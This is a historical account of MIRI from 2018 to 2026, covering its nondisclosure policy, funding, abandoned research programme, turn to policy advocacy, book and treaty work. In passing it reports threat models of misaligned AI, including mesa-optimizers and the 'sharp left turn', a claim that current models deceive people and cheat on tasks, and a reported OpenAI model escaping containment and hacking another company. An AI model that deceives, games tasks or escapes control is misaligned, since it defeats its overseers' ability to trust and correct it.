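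Finally, MIRI was in a hurry, and Soares did not think its early ideas were worth the time it would take to explain them. He compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could express it only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Other scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into a few equations. However, Maxwell found those equations by reading Faraday's work, so the comparison also supports sharing early ideas.

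Soares conceded that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and evaluate researchers, get outside feedback, and help others working on the same problems. Fundraising would also be harder, because donors would see less of the work, and keeping secrets would be a social and practical burden. MIRI would try to make up for the losses in recruitment, and Soares was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. He expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full.

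The Less Wrong discussion was mostly sympathetic, but several readers thought Soares had underestimated the harm to people outside MIRI. Ben Pace called the policy very bad for building a field, though sensible for an organization that cared only about its own research. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make breakthroughs were probably not researchers yet, and would learn the subject from whatever MIRI published. Another commenter, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit an AI's impact, worried about spending it rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

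The November 2018 newsletter mentioned the policy in part of one sentence, which listed the topics of Soares's post: the new research, deconfusion, "our decision to default to nondisclosure on new results", and why more people should apply to join (MIRI, 2018). The newsletter did not include his reasons for the policy or its drawbacks. The next item announced that MIRI's annual fundraiser was starting that day.

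### Funding work that donors could not read

The policy left donors with a dilemma. If they refused to fund secret research, they would encourage researchers to publish dangerous ideas in order to get paid. But if they funded it on trust, they could not tell a group with important secrets from one that had found nothing or had fooled itself. At least one long-standing donor stopped giving to MIRI in 2018 for this reason.

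Soares answered that MIRI could now afford to lose some support. Drawbacks like this had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, but money had since become less of a constraint. This explains why MIRI could survive the policy, but it doesn't help a donor judge the work. MIRI could have asked a few trusted outsiders to read the private research and report on its quality, but Soares did not propose this in his post.

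The 2018 fundraiser suggests that most donors were willing to trust MIRI. MIRI raised $951,817 from 348 people, well above its main target of $500,000. The total was less than half the previous year's, but slightly more people gave, and Buterin's gift alone accounts for about half of the drop.

### What filled the newsletter

While MIRI kept its main work private, its newsletter covered everything else. The November 2018 issue announced that *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, was complete, and called it the new introduction to agent foundations. Standard theory treats an agent as clearly separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game, but a real AI is a small part of its environment and may have parts that work against each other.

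The main technical item of mid-2019 was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. According to MIRI's *Newsletters* archive, it first appeared as a series of posts in June, and in the July issue MIRI called the finished paper one of its "new core resources on the alignment problem". The paper is about what happens when training produces a system that is itself an optimizer, with a goal that may differ from the one it was trained on. Soares had given the same problem as a reason for the 2017 research directions. Newsletter readers could therefore study the problem in depth, but they could not read about MIRI's own work on it.

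Lesser items included exercises on fixed-point theorems, workshops for computer scientists, and a post by Demski about a note-taking system that had made him more productive. There was also a lot of news from other organizations. MIRI's *July 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported that Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had tried to reproduce GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had been cautious about releasing, and that staff from OpenAI and MIRI had helped persuade him not to publish his version. MIRI quoted three paragraphs in which Leahy argued that researchers should feel free to delay a release on safety grounds, which was far more space than it had given its own reasons for secrecy in November.

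In its review of 2020, MIRI (2020) said that public work like this was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". It explained that, apart from the 2017 research directions, it was running many smaller projects, most of which were also private. For these years, then, the newsletter is a reliable list of what MIRI published but a poor guide to how its researchers spent their time.

### The end of the programme

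In the same review, posted in December 2020, Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, reported Soares's verdict that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. A year earlier, MIRI had reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results.

Soares said the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, whether the subject was too difficult, or whether the theory behind it was wrong. The cause mattered to other researchers, who should, for example, avoid the theory if it was wrong but might try the project again if MIRI had only carried it out badly. Because the details were still private, nobody outside MIRI could help find out which it was.

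In that month's newsletter, MIRI wrote that it had made "less concrete progress than we expected", was scaling back the work, and was looking for approaches with better odds. This was the first item, and MIRI called it its biggest update. The account was accurate but much milder than Soares's own words. Someone who read only the newsletter would have thought the programme was behind schedule, when its leaders had given up on it as their main plan.

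MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff to rural areas during the COVID-19 pandemic. This was nearly four times its 2017 budget. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, leaving it about $1 million short. It still decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter and to wait until it had firmer plans to present to donors.

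Those plans were undecided. MIRI might host several approaches to alignment, commit to a completely new one, or reuse parts of the 2017 work in another form. Some staff were leaving, some wanted to rescue the old projects, and others had started new experiments. MIRI was also considering moving away from Berkeley. Its leaders were no more hopeful about other people's research than before, and they warned that their next work would probably not resemble the approaches popular elsewhere.

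### Money without a plan, 2021–2022

The largest donation in MIRI's history arrived five months later. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported that the anonymous investor behind the $1.01 million gift of 2017 had given cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for about $15.6 million. MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of it a year until 2025. Buterin gave another $4.4 million. Soares had worried that secrecy would put donors off, but the two gifts brought in nearly $20 million at a time when MIRI had no main research programme.

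In November 2021, MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project offered people outside the organization a bounty of more than $1 million for a new kind of data set, which MIRI hoped to use to train AI models to show more of their inner workings. MIRI's leaders considered the project a long shot, but more promising than most ideas. They also hoped the bounty would attract someone able to build an organization around the project, because MIRI was short of people who could run things without much supervision.

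MIRI (2024) announced in May 2024 that it was shutting the project down and that neither hope had been fulfilled. Machine learning had advanced, and a data set that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. This time subscribers got a full explanation in the newsletter itself, including what MIRI had wanted and why the project had failed, which was easier to give than in 2020 because the project had been public from the start.

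By the summer of 2022, MIRI's leaders had become openly pessimistic. Bensinger opened the July issue with *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, in which Yudkowsky argues that AGI will probably cause an existential catastrophe and that researchers, including MIRI's own, are failing to prevent it. He followed it with a post by Soares on what Soares called the "sharp left turn". Soares predicted that at some point an AI's abilities would begin to carry over very well to new kinds of problems, but that its alignment training would not carry over as far. The AI would then be highly capable in situations where nothing reliably controlled it. Soares wanted far more people to work on this problem.

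Further down, the newsletter linked to Yudkowsky's *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which he had posted on April Fools' Day. Bensinger assured readers that only the title was a joke. In the post, Yudkowsky gave a very high estimate of the chance of disaster and advice on how to act in spite of it. Unlike the strategy posts MIRI had published in 2017 and 2020, it did not include research plans or a budget.

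Bensinger also added, in case it was not obvious, that MIRI's leaders believed humanity would lose nearly all of the future's value if it never built AGI, and that this would be "an unacceptably bad" outcome if it were a real option. Soares had already called never building AGI a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping out humanity, in a footnote to his 2018 post. Bensinger's note helps explain MIRI's later campaign against AI development because it shows that MIRI's leaders did not start from a dislike of the technology.

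### The gap

No newsletter appeared between July 2022 and April 2024. In the May 2024 issue, MIRI called this a "hiatus" and summarized the events subscribers had missed, beginning with the release of ChatGPT, but gave no reason for the break.

MIRI's later accounts may partly explain why the newsletter stopped. In its January 2024 strategy post, MIRI described "several years of reorienting and exploring different options" after the 2017–2020 programme. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had begun to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and had started to move towards communications and governance in 2023. Without a settled plan, MIRI may have had little to tell its supporters. That is a poor explanation for the gap in 2023, when its staff were writing and appearing in the media far more than before. The January 2024 post briefly mentions that MIRI would announce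 this work in the newsletter "again going forward".

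## Public communication and policy, 2023–2026

### The January 2024 strategy

Bourgon's strategy post of January 2024 set out three priorities, which MIRI had begun to follow in 2023. The first was policy work meant to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The second was communications, which Bourgon saw mainly as a way to help with the policy work. The third was research, part of which would now support the other two.

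Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. MIRI's leaders had put more hope in alignment research because the obstacles to a worldwide ban were so obvious. They changed their minds partly because alignment research had made so little progress, at MIRI and elsewhere, while OpenAI's language models had improved faster than some of them expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was nine years until AGI. The public and politicians had also taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

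The senior colleague who disagreed in a footnote thought that MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that it would achieve more in the next one to three years by giving regulators, scientific advisers and AI companies stronger technical arguments. This is a good objection, because Bourgon was mostly comparing plans for the world. Even if a treaty is humanity's best hope, MIRI may not be the right organization to work for one.

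According to another footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people were not yet clever enough to solve alignment. They wanted humanity to use the halt to enhance human intelligence, for instance by running copies of human brains on computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

### The newsletter returns

Subscribers heard about the new strategy three months later, when Stewart put it first in the April 2024 issue. He explained in one sentence that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about an agreement between governments. This was a much fuller explanation than subscribers had been given for the nondisclosure policy in 2018, but he left out Bourgon's view that the plan would very probably fail, the dissent, and the idea of enhancing human intelligence.

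The issue also covered nearly two years of news that the newsletter had missed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. It was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. In December 2023 Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a Senate forum on AI risk. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened the forum by asking each guest how likely doomsday was. These events show that MIRI had gained attention, but not that it had changed any policy.

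Bourgon had replaced Soares as chief executive, and Soares had become president. MIRI was also starting a team for technical governance, which is research on technical questions about AI rules and treaties, such as how to verify that a country is keeping to a limit. The team had two members, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. They would look for weaknesses in AI companies' voluntary safety policies and answer governments' requests for comments.

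In the May issue, MIRI listed what had changed in the wider world since July 2022. Most of the list was about politics. The Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Yudkowsky had argued in *TIME* that six months was not enough. The Center for AI Safety had then published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the three most cited AI researchers and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. MIRI was especially pleased with this statement because it was about extinction and anyone could understand it. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and the European Union had passed its AI Act. The list supports MIRI's claim that politicians were listening, but the laws and orders on it mostly required companies to test and report on their models,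 and none came close to halting AI development.

### "Shut it down"

In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024), published on 29 May, communications manager Gretta Duleba said MIRI's objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. She feared that the usual political bargaining would reduce any law meant to keep humanity alive to a useless compromise. She thought politicians would pass a strong enough law only if they truly understood that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

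Until then, MIRI wanted governments and AI companies to take the smaller step of building an "off-switch". Duleba used this term for international controls on computing power, and procedures for using them, that could stop any dangerous project. Politicians not yet convinced of the danger could support this, since it would commit them only to being able to stop such a project.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She replied that many other groups already took that approach, and that some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would motivate such drastic action. She accepted that politicians might stop inviting MIRI for a while, and that the team was new to this work and probably making mistakes.

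Duleba distinguished between "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that follow the news. MIRI would begin with rock content. She said her team would leave protests to others, though some staff took part as individuals. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, since he was already short of time and energy, and she hoped to find another spokesperson.

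MIRI's summary of the strategy in the June issue included the shutdown and the off-switch but not the list of exclusions. The next item reported Bensinger's argument that the United States should not race to build superintelligence, and quoted his sentence "If anyone builds it, everyone dies," which became the title of a book fifteen months later.

### The agent foundations team leaves

The June issue also announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. In January, Bourgon had written that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. MIRI now explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. Its leaders had considered refocusing the team, or keeping it as a separately funded group under MIRI's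 legal umbrella, but decided to part ways.

This was one of the newsletter's more candid announcements, but still gentle. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been unemployed for just over a month, and the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He planned to keep working on when one intelligence can trust another, the question behind the Löbian obstacle.

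Readers on Less Wrong, where MIRI posted *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), saw a contradiction in MIRI's position. One argued that a pause is useful because people can do something with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not at least house research on the problems that someone would still have to solve. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was glad agent foundations existed, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves. Another reader thought the researchers would be better off running their own organization than staying in one that had lost faith in their work. That may be true in principle, but a new network for several of them attracted little funding.

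### A slow first year

When the strategy came out, some supporters wondered whether an organization that recruited for technical ability could do policy and outreach. MIRI's own account of 2024 suggests their doubts had some basis. The communications team began the year with two people, Bensinger and Duleba, and hired three more by the end of April. Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt but disagreed about what would persuade people. Senior staff knew the many mistakes clever readers make about MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted the other's methods, and by the spring Duleba saw this as a major obstacle to finishing anything.

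The new website missed its launch dates in 2024. Mitchell Howe, one of the new writers, reported that some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published, and that they planned to err toward publishing too much in 2025. He also noted that media demand for interviews had fallen since 2023.

### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was MIRI's attempt to reach a mass audience. The book claims that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans in every ability) with anything like present methods and understanding.

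A separate introduction on MIRI's website, which Bensinger and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, reposted to Less Wrong, breaks the case into steps:

1. AI will not stop at the human level. In Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
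4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
5. Governments can still prevent this if they act aggressively enough.

Most of the disagreement is about the third and fourth steps.

MIRI announced the book in May 2025. In the June issue, MIRI asked readers to preorder it and invited them to two online events with the authors and a contest to design advertisements. MIRI also listed endorsements from the security expert Bruce Schneier, the economist Ben Bernanke and several former national security officials. In September, MIRI (2025) announced the book's release. The book reached number 8 and then number 7 on the *New York Times* bestseller list.

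MIRI (2025) told subscribers in December that the book's launch was a success, and named admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. The accompanying fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025) was more balanced. It said that journalists' reactions were often polarized, that some had dismissed the book, and that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it would bring in. MIRI also thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. Members of Congress had told its staff that the book influenced their thinking, but MIRI did not yet know how much of this would lead to action.

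### What a halt would require

Meanwhile, the technical governance team had been working out how a halt might work in practice. Governments would need to know that others were not secretly continuing development. The team's report on verification, which MIRI summarized for general readers in 2026, covers ways to track where AI chips are, ensure that nobody uses them for large-scale training, and evaluate what AI models can do.

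In late 2025 the team published a draft international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Follow-up posts explained the proposed limits on computing power and why the team thought countries could enforce them. Another report compared four ways of governing AI and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI had also rejected the compromise of a single project under international control. A September 2025 post on its blog predicted that such a project would most likely kill everyone too.

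MIRI's researchers unsurprisingly agreed with its leaders that a halt was needed. The work on verification is more useful to outsiders, who can check whether a method would work without accepting MIRI's view of the danger. Muehlhauser had liked mathematics for a similar reason in 2013. The verification work also found readers in the industry, including Jack Clark, whose *Import AI 421* described the team's paper on the tools needed to slow or stop AI progress. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies whose work MIRI wants to halt.

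By December 2025 the team had hired a former White House official, and Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. But MIRI acknowledged that the team had mostly dealt with broad questions and was only beginning to write proposals detailed enough for a politician to use.

### The 2025 fundraiser

Duleba had promised a fundraiser in 2024, but MIRI did not hold one until December 2025, its first in six years. It wanted two years of reserves. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and had $10 million, so it was $6 million short. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million in donations, leaving $4.4 million for donors to give.

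MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in $3,402,437, about 57% of its target. Donors gave $1,802,437, and matching funds added $1.6 million. MIRI had also announced that it had raised "just over $1.8M" and secured all the matching funds, without making clear that the $1.8M excluded the match. More than two-thirds of the donors' money arrived on or after Christmas Day. About 350 people gave, and more than half were new donors.

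MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever, which is true only if the match is counted, since the 2017 fundraiser raised $2.5 million. Two large gifts soon made up for the shortfall. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million in January 2026, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

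Subscribers learned little of this from the newsletter. MIRI had opened the December issue with the appeal, but it did not report the result in March, and in June it mentioned only "some generous donations" and linked to the details.

### Criticism of MIRI's record and its argument

*MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* also drew criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and budgets, and for evidence that its past projects had worked. Duncan Sabien, of the communications team, replied that MIRI was looking for donors who would pay for a range of unusual experiments and accept that many would fail. He counted the agent foundations work and the book as clear successes. He thought a large research push had been the right bet, but said it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing".

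The complaint about budgets was only partly fair, because the appeal gave the range of MIRI's yearly spending since 2019 and a breakdown of its plans for 2026. The question about evidence was harder to answer. Sabien said he could not offer comparisons that would help an outsider judge future projects, because MIRI meant to try things it had never done. Donors therefore still had to rely on trust, as they had under the nondisclosure policy, though they could now see the results.

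Other readers attacked the argument itself. One quoted Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk* magazine. Collier pointed out that in 2008 Yudkowsky had imagined AI as hand-written code, and that he had long been sceptical of the neural networks that now dominate the field. She thought it suspicious that MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same when the technology had changed completely. Today's systems also learn from human writing, which carries human values, so they might be safer than the ones he had imagined.

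Sabien answered that the argument had never depended on the type of AI, only on how powerful a system is and how precisely anyone can specify its goals. He said neural networks make the problem worse, because even their makers do not understand how they work inside. He added that the book's online supplement discussed the point about human writing in detail.

A third reader replied that Sabien was defending the claim that superintelligence will be hard to make safe, which is weaker than the book's claim that it will almost certainly kill everyone. The reader argued that a powerful AI might, for example, strike a deal with humans, or have no goals of its own and act as a tool, and that MIRI would need to show how real systems work to rule out such cases. Sabien denied that his position differed from the book's, and pointed out that current models already deceive people and cheat on tasks,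 as MIRI had predicted.

The third reader made the stronger argument in this exchange. MIRI's general argument gives a strong reason to expect danger from any very powerful AI whose goals nobody can check, but it is not enough to justify near-certainty of extinction. The misbehaviour Sabien cited does support MIRI's argument, though it supports the third step more than the fourth.

On Less Wrong, critics had raised the more practical worry in 2024 that MIRI did not engage enough with informed sceptics. One predicted that AI companies would bring such people to testify before Congress. Another reader thought MIRI should spend its limited time on policymakers who were new to the subject, because their questions were different. This priority is sensible, but MIRI would still need good answers if a sceptic and a politician were in the same room.

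### From newsletter to daily news

By March 2026 the communications team had grown from 5 people to 13, and MIRI planned to use the extra staff to try many kinds of content. MIRI had also moved far from its 2024 plan. It still did not run protests, but it was now recruiting for them. The March issue advertised a San Francisco march organized by another group, Stop the AI Race, at which Soares was due to speak. The marchers made a milder demand than MIRI's own, asking the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit to a pause if every other major company did the same.

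*Announcing: AI StopWatch*, the June 2026 issue, reported that *The AI Doc*, a film MIRI had promoted, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. The film's makers told MIRI that this was more than a typical documentary earns in its whole run, but MIRI judged that the film had not reached a critical mass. The issue also introduced AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary on AI seven days a week. Its coverage includes jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content, because MIRI hoped that readers who came for these subjects would be more willing to consider its views on extinction. Two years earlier, the newsletter had quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that "AI safety" was becoming a name for everything from preventing extinction to fair bank loans.

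Soares had also become the other spokesperson that Duleba wanted. He made most of the appearances in the June issue, including a debate whose host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, came out in favour of a treaty banning superintelligence. In October, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported in *Fortune* that Soares had stopped saving for retirement and thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left.

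By then AI risk was a major news story. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of such companies had asked for the tools needed to slow down, and that an OpenAI model had escaped its containment and hacked another company. Perrigo's *TIME* article *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) described the struggle to turn such warnings into action.

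MIRI responded with an update, *Meeting the moment*, which opens by saying that the global conversation on AI has begun. Its examples are Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown and the incidents with rogue AI. MIRI had been working for this kind of public attention since 2023, but its own part in creating it is hard to judge because the immediate causes came from inside the AI companies. Those companies' leaders and staff were also asking for less than MIRI, which wants governments to halt frontier development everywhere.
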